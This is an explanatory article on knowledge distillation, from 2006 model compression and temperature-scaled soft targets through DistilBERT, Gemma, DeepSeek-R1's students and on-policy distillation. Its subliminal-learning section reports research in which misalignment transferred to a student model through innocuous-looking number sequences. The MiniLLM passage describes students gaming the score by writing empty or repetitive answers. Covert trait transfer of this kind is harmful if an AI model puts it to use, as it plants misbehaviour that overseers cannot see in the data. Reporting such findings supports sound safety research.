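# Knowledge distillation: from model compression to small frontier-class models

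## Copying a large model's probabilities into a small one

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher performs well but is usually too expensive to run for many users. The student is usually smaller and is meant to keep most of the teacher's accuracy while costing much less to run. Engineers first applied the method to models that sort images, sounds or rows of a table into categories. It also works for language models because they, too, choose from a fixed list, in their case the tokens (words or parts of words) that could come next.

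A model that sorts inputs into categories is a classifier. For each input, a neural-network classifier computes one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to reduce a loss. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy,

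H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where p is the target distribution and q is the model's own. An ordinary label is a hard target: p is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, and the loss reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. It is about 0.1 when the model puts 90% on the right answer and about 4.6 when it puts 1% there.

An ensemble, which averages the predictions of many classifiers, is usually more accurate than a single classifier. Its members start from different random values, differ in design, or train on different parts of the data, so their mistakes differ and partly cancel. But prediction is slow because every member has to run on every input. In *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020) found that the most accurate ensembles from automated tools, which often contain over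 100 models, can be 10,000 times slower than their individual models. Much of an ensemble is also redundant. In their lecture slides *Dark knowledge*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean write that ensembles have "very very little knowledge per parameter".

### Model compression and its synthetic data

Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil addressed this cost in *Model Compression* (2006). They ran a large ensemble on unlabelled inputs, recorded its outputs, and trained a small neural network to reproduce them. The idea had precursors. Menke's master's thesis, *Artificial Neural Network Simplification Through Oracle Learning*, used a larger model as an "oracle" for a smaller one on unlabelled data. The 2006 work stood out for its degree of compression. According to Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), the small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters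 than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. However, as Fakoor and colleagues note, the work covered only two-class problems with neural-network students, and a problem with many classes needed a separate student for each class.

Once a teacher exists, it can label any input, but someone still has to supply the inputs. The inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher are called the transfer set. Fresh inputs are better for this than the teacher's own training data, where the teacher is most likely to have overfitted, that is, to have memorised accidents of the data. If no fresh inputs exist, someone has to create them. Random numbers are unsuitable because a small student would waste its capacity on inputs that never occur.

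The 2006 answer was an algorithm named MUNGE. *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a blog post with a Python implementation, gives the procedure for tables of continuous values:

1. Scale every attribute (column) to run from 0 to 1, and make a copy of the dataset.
2. Take an example e and find its nearest neighbour e′, the other example at the smallest distance.
3. Go through the attributes one by one. With probability p, exchange the two examples' values and add noise: draw e's new value from a normal distribution centred on the neighbour's old value, and the neighbour's new value from one centred on e's old value. Both distributions have a standard deviation equal to the gap between the old values divided by a constant s. Otherwise leave both values alone.
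4. Repeat for every example. The altered copy is one batch of synthetic data.
5. Return to the original dataset and start again, as many times as the desired size requires.

If e's value is 0.2, its neighbour's is 0.6 and s is 2, the standard deviation is 0.2, so e's new value will be around 0.6 and the neighbour's around 0.2. The ensemble then labels the new rows. Exchanging values only between neighbours keeps the rows plausible, whereas drawing each column independently could pair an adult's height with an infant's weight. Fakoor and colleagues interpret MUNGE as a few steps of Gibbs sampling, a standard technique that redraws one variable at a time given the current values of the others.

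MUNGE's results depend heavily on p and s, and later methods do better. In *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018) compressed a forest of 500 decision trees into a single tree. One task was to predict whether a web page would be of lasting interest. The score was the chance that the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. A tree trained on the labels scored 0.731. Copying the forest's outputs on the original training data raised this to 0.856, on MUNGE data to 0.878, and on data from a generative adversarial network (a network trained to produce realistic fakes) to 0.882. The forest itself scored 0.889. On a particle-physics task with 100,000 training examples, copying on the original data raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.7%, while copying on MUNGE data raised it to 64.9%, so the synthetic inputs mattered more than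 the teacher's labels.

Ba and Caruana used compression to show that networks with a single hidden layer could match deeper ones in speech and image recognition. On a speech benchmark, a single-layer network had a 23.1% error rate when it trained on the labels and 21.6% when it copied an ensemble of nine deep networks. A three-layer network of similar size had a 21.9% error rate when it trained on the labels.

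### Dark knowledge and temperature

Geoffrey Hinton called the 2006 paper "widely ignored" in the abstract of his talk "Dark Knowledge", listed among BayLearn's *Keynotes*. Dark knowledge was his name for what a teacher's very small probabilities reveal. FastML's *Geoff Hinton's Dark Knowledge* reprints an example in which an ensemble gives a picture of a BMW a one-in-a-billion chance of being a garbage truck, which is still far more than its chance of being a carrot. Neither probability affects the classification, but their ratio shows which classes the teacher treats as similar.

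Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built the standard form of distillation on this observation. They trained the student on the teacher's full probability distribution, which they called a soft target. With handwritten digits, the teacher may give one image of a 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Both images have the same hard target, the label 2, and a label for one of ten digits can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. The soft targets also show which image looks more like a 3.

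Cross-entropy makes poor use of this. It weights each class by its target probability, so a class at 10⁻⁶ has almost no influence on training. Ba and Caruana got round the problem by having the student match the teacher's logits directly, with a squared-error loss. Hinton and colleagues instead divided the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly without changing the order of the classes. For a teacher with logits 10, 5 and 1:

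| Temperature | Class A (logit 10) | Class B (logit 5) | Class C (logit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.349 | 0.332 | 0.319 |

At T = 1, the target is nearly a hard label. At T = 5, the two wrong answers together have about a third of the probability. B is still about 2.2 times as likely as C, down from about 55 times at T = 1, because dividing the logits by T takes the T-th root of every ratio between probabilities.

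The student uses the same high temperature as the teacher while it trains, and returns to T = 1 afterwards. Where true labels exist, Hinton and colleagues found that it helps to use them as well. The full loss is a weighted average of two cross-entropies:

L = (1 − w) · T² · H(teacher at T, student at T) + w · H(true label, student at 1)

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean generally got the best results when they gave the true labels considerably less weight than the soft targets, which are the large model's probabilities. A small student cannot match the soft targets exactly, and also training it on the true labels shifts its errors towards the correct answer.

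### Matching logits as the high-temperature limit

The T² in the loss and the link to logit matching both come out of one short calculation. Let the teacher's logits be vᵢ, the student's zᵢ, and the number of classes N. At temperature T the teacher's probabilities are pᵢ and the student's are qᵢ. The gradient of the soft cross-entropy C, which tells training how far to move each student logit, is

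∂C/∂zᵢ = (1/T)(qᵢ − pᵢ)

The factor 1/T appears because zᵢ enters the softmax as zᵢ/T. When T is large compared with the logits, every exponent is close to zero, and eˣ is approximately 1 + x. So

qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ zⱼ/T)

and the same holds for pᵢ with v in place of z. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the softmax unchanged, so one can shift each set to have a mean of zero. The sums in the denominators then vanish, and what remains is

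∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N·T²)

Apart from the constant 1/(N·T²), this is the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², half the squared difference between the two logits, so distillation at high temperature amounts to matching logits. In the bottom row of the table, which illustrates the approximation, each probability is approximately 1/3 plus a small correction proportional to that logit's difference from the average.

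The same expression explains the T² in the loss. Without it, the soft term's gradient would shrink roughly as 1/T², making it about 400 times weaker at T = 20 than at T = 1, while the hard term's gradient would stay the same. Multiplying the soft term by T² keeps the balance between the two roughly constant at different temperatures.

The equivalence holds only if both models' logits are shifted to have a mean of zero. This discards information that Ba and Caruana think the student should learn, such as the difference between logits of 10, 20, 30 and of −10, 0, 10, which produce identical probabilities. At lower temperatures, the student can also ignore classes whose logits are far below the average, because both models give them probabilities near zero and the gradient there is tiny. Hinton and colleagues noted that ignoring these logits could help, since ordinary training barely constrains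 them and they may be mostly noise, but could also lose useful knowledge. They left the question of which effect matters more to experiment.

### The digit and speech experiments

The first tests used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, which Hinton and colleagues trained with dropout (randomly switching units off to discourage overfitting) and with images shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, with 800 units per layer and trained without dropout or shifted images, made 146. When the teacher's soft targets at T = 20 were added to its training, the same small network made 74 errors, closing about nine-tenths of the gap. Its transfer set contained no shifted images, so anything it gained from them came through the teacher's probabilities. The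 comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of soft targets, because the small network was otherwise trained without regularisation, and dropout alone might have recovered part of the difference.

When the student had 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which suggests that ignoring the most negative logits helps a very small student.

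In another experiment, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student then made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the errors occurred because the bias added to the logit for "3" was much too low. After they raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and classified 98.6% of the threes correctly, although it had trained on no image of a 3. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits. With a transfer set of only 7s and 8s, a similar correction cut the error rate from 47.3% to 13.2%. They chose both corrections to give the best result on the test set, so the figures show the accuracy possible with the student's features, not what an engineer would get without examples of the missing digits.

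The speech experiment was closer to commercial use. The baseline was a slightly outdated version of the acoustic model in Android voice search, which had about 85 million parameters and was trained on 2,000 hours of speech. It assigned one of 14,000 labels to each short frame of sound. Hinton and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in their random starting values, then distilled them into one network of the original size.

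| System | Frames classified correctly | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline model | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Distilled single model | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The distilled model kept 1.9 points of the ensemble's 2.2-point gain in frame accuracy and took a tenth of the computation to run. The ensemble lowered the rate of word errors, which are what users notice, by only 0.2 points.

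A second speech experiment compared hard labels and soft targets using the same 3% of the training data. With hard labels, the baseline network's accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then fell as it overfitted. A network trained on soft targets from a model that had seen all the data settled at 57.0% and did not need early stopping.

On an internal Google collection of 100 million images, Hinton and colleagues raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1% by adding 61 specialist networks, each trained on a group of easily confused classes. They hoped to distil the specialists back into a single network but had not yet shown that they could.

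### Why soft targets help

Researchers still don't agree on why distillation works. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* that it is "still not clear how and why distillation works", and Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) begin *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* by remarking that "many hypotheses compete".

Hinton's explanation was that the student learns from the teacher's information about similar classes, and the missing-3 experiment is hard to explain without it. A comparison by Fakoor and colleagues also supports this explanation. They labelled MUNGE's synthetic rows with either the teacher's probabilities or only its top choice. On problems with several classes, students averaged 82.8% with the probabilities and 81.0% with the top choice, while on two-class problems they averaged 83.7% and 83.6%. This difference is consistent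 with dark knowledge, because a two-class problem has only one wrong answer and so no ratio between wrong answers to learn from. The evidence is only suggestive, because the averages cover 30 datasets split over three kinds of task.

Another view is that soft targets act as regularisation, keeping the student from becoming overconfident about its training examples. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) describes this as a common account. If this were the full explanation, then label smoothing, which takes a little probability off the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others without using a teacher, should work nearly as well. Lanzillotta and colleagues tried this on a set of images in 100 classes. With a tenth of the training data, plain labels gave 35.4% accuracy, smoothing added 0.4 points and distillation added 25.5. With all the data, plain labels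 gave 74.4%, smoothing added 0.5 points and distillation added 2.1. They reject the label-smoothing hypothesis, and these results support them, though the test doesn't rule out subtler kinds of regularisation that vary from one input to the next. Some evidence also counts against the dark knowledge explanation. Earlier studies that they cite found that students benefited from teachers whose pattern of similarities between classes was random.

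The third account is that a teacher's probabilities are less noisy than hard labels. Suppose that 70% of images like a certain blurry one show a dog. Hard labels for such images are sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, so they push the student's parameters in different directions, while a good teacher gives 0.7 every time. Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, with a student that has access to only some of the teacher's input variables. Training on labels and training on the teacher's predictions lead to the same final student, but the predictions remove the gradient noise caused by randomness in the labels. The student therefore learns faster, and the speedup grows with that randomness. Xie and colleagues also distilled a small language model, GPT-2 medium, into a smaller one. The student reached a given loss in fewer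 steps on every subset of text, with the largest reduction where the next word was hardest to predict.

Differences in the teacher's data explain much of the apparent conflict between a benefit in speed alone and a gain of 25 points in accuracy. In the finite-data theorem of Xie and colleagues, teacher and student share one dataset. In the experiments of Lanzillotta and colleagues, as in the 3% speech test, the teacher had trained on far more examples than the student, so its outputs carried information that the student's data lacked. The advantage of distillation shrank as the student's share of the data grew, and ordinary labels worked better than distillation once the student had more data than the teacher. The 2.1-point gain that remains with equal data is harder to explain, since the proofs cover much simpler models than deep networks.

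Even a good explanation of how distillation works in image classifiers may not apply to text models. Lanzillotta and colleagues also measured how closely a student's internal features resembled the teacher's. Distillation increased the resemblance on images, most of all when data were scarce, but on text, distilled students often resembled their teacher less than students trained on ordinary labels did.

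## Training language models on text a teacher writes

A language model is a classifier that runs once per token. It uses the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary training uses the token that came next in the document as a hard target at each position. A distilled student can learn from the teacher's probabilities instead, so a document of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 soft targets.

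The loss at each position in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, with tokens as the classes. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and averages it over all positions in the text:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

Here x runs over the vocabulary. If p is the teacher and q is the student, this equals the cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on the teacher, so both losses have the same gradient. Swapping p and q gives a different loss.

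### DistilBERT and Gemma 3

In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) compressed BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Soft targets work the same way for this model. When the word after "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful" is hidden, BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to "future", "story" and "world", whereas a hard target would count only one of these as right.

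Sanh and colleagues gave DistilBERT half of BERT's layers and initialized it with a copy of every second one. They trained it jointly to match BERT's soft targets, predict words hidden in the text, and align its internal vectors with BERT's. DistilBERT had 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million and finished a test run in 410 seconds instead of 668. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, it averaged 77.0 to BERT's 79.5. The drop was larger on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell from 69.3% to 59.9%.

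The student benefited from its teacher's layers as well as its soft targets. Removing the soft targets from the loss lowered the GLUE average by 2.96 points, while starting from random parameters instead of the teacher's layers lowered it by 3.69. Removing the true words from the loss lowered the average by only 0.31.

Later models have much larger vocabularies, so their soft targets take a lot of space to store. Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters, have a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. At two bytes per logit, storing every logit would take about half a megabyte per position, or about a million terabytes for the smallest model's two trillion training tokens. *FastDraft* (2024) stored only the largest logits, which made fine-tuning six to nine times faster than running the teacher at every step. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) instead sampled 256 tokens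 per position in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, set the other tokens' probabilities to zero, and rescaled the sampled ones to sum to one.

The Gemma Team used distillation both in pre-training, the long first stage on general text, and in the later stage that turns the model into an assistant. The 4-billion-parameter assistant scored 75.6% on the MATH benchmark, against 55.6% for the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model. It scored lower than the older model on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with 43.6% against 56.9%. The team also changed the data and the reinforcement learning, and did not report results for a version trained without a teacher, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from distillation.

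Earlier studies often found a capacity gap, meaning that past some point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student. In a controlled test, the Gemma Team trained the same student model separately with a small and a large teacher. The small teacher was better for short training runs and the large one for long runs. The team suspects that a weaker teacher acts as regularisation, which helps most when training is short.

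### Whole sequences instead of single tokens

Soft targets at each token show the student how the teacher would continue a text that a person wrote. They do not show which complete texts the teacher would write itself. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried to transfer this as well, in machine translation. A translation model gives a whole sentence t a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the source sentence s and the words before it. The ideal loss is then

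−Σₜ p(t | s) log q(t | s)

with p for the teacher, q for the student, and t running over every possible translation. Nobody can compute this sum. With the 50,000-word vocabulary of the English–German experiment, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words.

In sequence-level distillation, Kim and Rush replaced the teacher's distribution with its single most probable translation. Finding that translation exactly is also intractable, so they approximated it with beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps only the most probable partial translations at each step, in this case five. The teacher translated every source sentence in the training set, and the student trained on these translations with the ordinary loss, as if people had written them, without using the teacher's probabilities.

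The table gives the English–German results in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step, which is faster than beam search.

| System | Parameters | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 221 million | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student, human translations only | 84 million | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student, soft targets at each word | 84 million | 15.4 | 17.7 |
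| Student, sequence-level distillation | 84 million | 18.9 | 19.0 |

With greedy decoding, the sequence-level student came within 0.6 points of the teacher's beam search and translated about ten times as many words per second.

It is surprising that this worked, because the teacher assigned its greedy translation only 1.3% of its probability on average. Kim and Rush hypothesize that a small student does better if it models only the region around the teacher's preferred translation, without using parameters on all the other acceptable ones. In support of this, the student trained on the teacher's translations assigned 16.9% of its probability to its own greedy translation, compared with 0.9% for a student trained on human translations. It also became worse at predicting human translations, even though its own translations improved.

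On a much smaller Thai–English dataset, soft targets and teacher translations worked about equally well with beam search (13.6 and 13.4). Using both gave 14.2, so they seem to carry partly different information. Kim and Rush also had the English–German teacher produce 35 candidates per sentence and kept the one closest to the human translation. Further training the teacher on these selected translations raised its score with greedy decoding from 17.7 to 19.6, so selected outputs can be better training data than the model's usual output.

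### The attempts to copy ChatGPT

Sequence-level distillation needs only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher's owner sells access to its answers but keeps its probabilities private. In 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on answers from ChatGPT and other OpenAI models. Vicuna was one of the resulting models, and its developers claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

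In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

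On the Natural Questions benchmark, however, which tests factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data brought little or no improvement in knowledge, coding or problem solving, but larger base models did better on all three. The students had instead learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA used a list 13% of the time before imitation and 81% after training on 150 million tokens of imitation data. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt used a list 83% of the time. The students' tone became authoritative in 98% of answers, whether or not the content was right.

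Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written, the same LLaMA model scored 27, closing about two-thirds of the gap. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it many of the tested facts. It more probably learned to recall what it already knew and answer briefly. The drop to 15 may also be partly due to format, since the test rewards short, exact answers and the model had learned to give long ones from the conversations. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training conflicted with the benchmarks.

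*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it gained in pre-training. Matching ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks would take either a better base model or a dataset of ChatGPT outputs closer in size to a pre-training corpus.

### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that imitation could transfer more than style. Its model R1 writes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before the final answer. R1 learned to do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek then fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 804,745 samples (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

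About 600,000 of these samples were reasoning problems, mainly in mathematics and code. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each, and DeepSeek kept only those that were correct, readable and in a single language. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing and translation and came partly from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model. The samples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set has about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. DeepSeek trained the students only on this text, without reinforcement learning.

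DeepSeek also ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B to test whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
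| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled 32B model scored higher on every test, with a 25.6-point lead on AIME. This is strong evidence that copying a good reasoner can work better than having a smaller model learn the same methods by trial and error. However, distillation required training R1 first, so the two approaches did not use equal resources. DeepSeek-AI also cautioned that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

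These results contradict the broad claim that imitation cannot improve problem solving, but they fit much of the 2023 evidence. DeepSeek used far more data, checked that the answers were correct, and trained its students on the reasoning as well as the answers. Its students also started from stronger base models, which Gudibande and colleagues had said were needed. The gains were largest in mathematics, where one method applies to many problems. On GPQA, which also requires scientific knowledge, the 1.5B student remained well below GPT-4o.

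### Small students and long reasoning traces

Long traces do not help every student model. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long traces from a reasoning model with short ones from an ordinary model of the same size and, separately, solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

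| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, while larger students did better with long ones. The Llama models followed the same pattern. The evidence on teacher size is weaker. The large teacher clearly hurt only the very smallest students, and the two teachers were about equal for students with 3 billion parameters.

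The 3B Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short ones, better than with either kind alone. Mixing solutions from large and small teachers in the same ratio gave 45.8. A 3B Llama student gained less, scoring 35.1 with mixed traces and 33.1 with short ones. Li and colleagues think small models lack the subject knowledge to follow long reasoning, and they found a smaller penalty in a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics. They also found that long traces mostly changed how often students used words such as "wait" and "but", which resembles the 2023 finding that students pick up style first.

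The limit probably depends on the amount of training as well as the student's size. DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned from about 100 times as many samples and did well in mathematics, and the Gemma Team's large teacher was also better only after long training. But none of these studies tested this directly by varying the number of long traces for a very small student.

### Is distillation without logits too inefficient?

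*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* describes logits as "a richer signal" than text because they reveal the whole distribution over the vocabulary, and Kim and Rush note that soft targets make gradients less variable. Partly on these grounds, a sceptic in 2026 can still object that R1's students are a special case and that distillation without logits is generally too inefficient to matter.

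Training on text sampled from the teacher gives the same gradient, on average, as training on the teacher's full probabilities (soft targets). Suppose the teacher gives token i probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ. With soft targets, the gradient for that token's logit is qᵢ − pᵢ. With one token sampled from the teacher, it is qᵢ − 1 if the sample is token i and qᵢ otherwise, which averages to qᵢ − pᵢ. The standard deviation of this single-sample estimate is √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). If pᵢ is 0.7, that is about 0.46, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 84 samples. If pᵢ is 0.99, the standard deviation is about 0.1 with a single sample. Not having the teacher's logits therefore matters most where the teacher is unsure, and much less in the many places where the next token is nearly certain.

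The teacher's logits also remove only part of the noise, because even a student trained on them at every position learns from a limited number of texts sampled from the teacher.

The best-known successes trained on selected teacher outputs rather than unbiased samples. Kim and Rush used beam search to find the teacher's most probable translations, and DeepSeek discarded wrong answers. Both choices moved the training data away from the teacher's distribution and towards outputs more useful to the student. In the English–German experiment, training on teacher text worked better than training on soft targets for human text. Text also has a practical advantage because any model can train on it, while matching probabilities token by token is simplest when teacher and student share a vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) treats training on text and matching probabilities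 as variants of one method and gives R1's students as an example of the text variant.

The objection is therefore right that training on text is less efficient per token than training on logits, but the method is still important, since DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 samples were enough for large gains. DeepSeek did not report a comparison with logits, so it is unknown how many fewer samples would have been enough.

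### Subliminal learning

Teacher text can also transfer traits that have nothing to do with its content. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher prompted to love a certain animal wrote only sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal. They also transferred misalignment, a tendency towards harmful answers, this way. Transfer generally failed when teacher and student had different base models. Their explanation is that if two networks start from the same parameters, training the student a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any data also moves its parameters towards the teacher's, which changes its behaviour on other inputs. Abilities can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions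 raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. Part of the effect may come from simple statistics. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), small models kept 40–92% of the effect when trained on random draws from the teacher's distribution of first numbers instead of its actual sequences. The effect is also unreliable. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports almost no change in two Llama 3 students whose teachers got the trait from a prompt.

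## On-policy distillation: the teacher scores what the student writes

A student trained only on its teacher's text learns to continue text the teacher wrote. When it later writes on its own, an early slip, such as a wrong sign in an equation, means it must continue text the teacher would probably never have produced. Because it wasn't trained on such text, its next tokens are more likely to be wrong too, and the errors compound. The problem is worst in long answers. If each token had a 1-in-1,000 chance of such a slip, a 100-token answer would contain at least one about 10% of the time, and a 5,000-token reasoning trace more than 99% of the time.

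Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model trains on its own attempts, but it usually gives only one reward for a whole attempt. If a student gets a wrong answer after two pages of working, the reward doesn't show which step was wrong. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token of the student's own attempts. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a blog post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares the three methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. Off-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's text, is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a strong player grade each of your own moves.

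### The algorithm

1. The student samples an answer to a prompt, one token at a time. Call the probability it gave each chosen token q.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's answer and computes the probability p that it would have given each of those tokens at the same point.
3. The training signal for each token is log p − log q.
4. An update makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely.
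5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is about −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is about +1.4. The teacher generates no text, so it can process the whole answer in a single pass. The student, which usually takes less compute to run, does the slower step of generating the text.

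Each token's score depends on the text before it. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a 4-billion-parameter student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The tokens that began the mistaken reasoning got strongly negative scores, but the wrong final answer did not, because it followed predictably from that reasoning.

### Forward and reverse KL

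Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, the signal equals minus the reverse KL divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x) log (q(x) / p(x))

Ordinary distillation uses the forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), which weights each outcome by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters because a small student usually can't match its teacher exactly. If it could, both would be zero. Suppose the teacher gives outcome A 90% and outcome B 10%, and the student can only be one of the two in the table.

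| | A | B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% | 10% | | |
| Spread-out student | 60% | 40% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Concentrated student | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Minimising forward KL selects the spread-out student, because the concentrated one almost never produces B, which the teacher produces a tenth of the time. Reverse KL penalises the spread-out student more, for producing B four times as often as the teacher, so minimising it selects the concentrated one. When B stands for the many odd continuations that a teacher rarely writes, the concentrated student's text is more reliable but less varied.

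### GKD and MiniLLM

Two papers from June 2023 brought the method to language models. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea from imitation learning, in which a robot or program learns from an expert's demonstrations and can drift into situations the expert never met. Their algorithm, Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), lets the user choose what fraction of the training text the student writes and how to measure the distance between student and teacher. They distilled a teacher with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 to 800 million. Training on the student's own text produced 2.1 times the improvement of earlier distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic reasoning.

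GKD can use divergences other than reverse KL. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task, and they used forward KL for summarisation and arithmetic in their main comparison. *Micius-Flash* (2026) also applies forward KL to text the student writes, using the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position and grouping the rest together. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that recent work increasingly favours reverse KL because it performs better, but warns that the loss can be low even when the student poorly matches the teacher on less likely tokens.

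*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used reverse KL over whole answers, so each token's score also included the scores of the tokens after it. The sum favoured short answers, and students learned to write nothing. Small students also learned to repeat phrases, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and the teacher scores them highly. To counter these problems, Gu and colleagues averaged the later scores instead of adding them up, and mixed some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's sampling.

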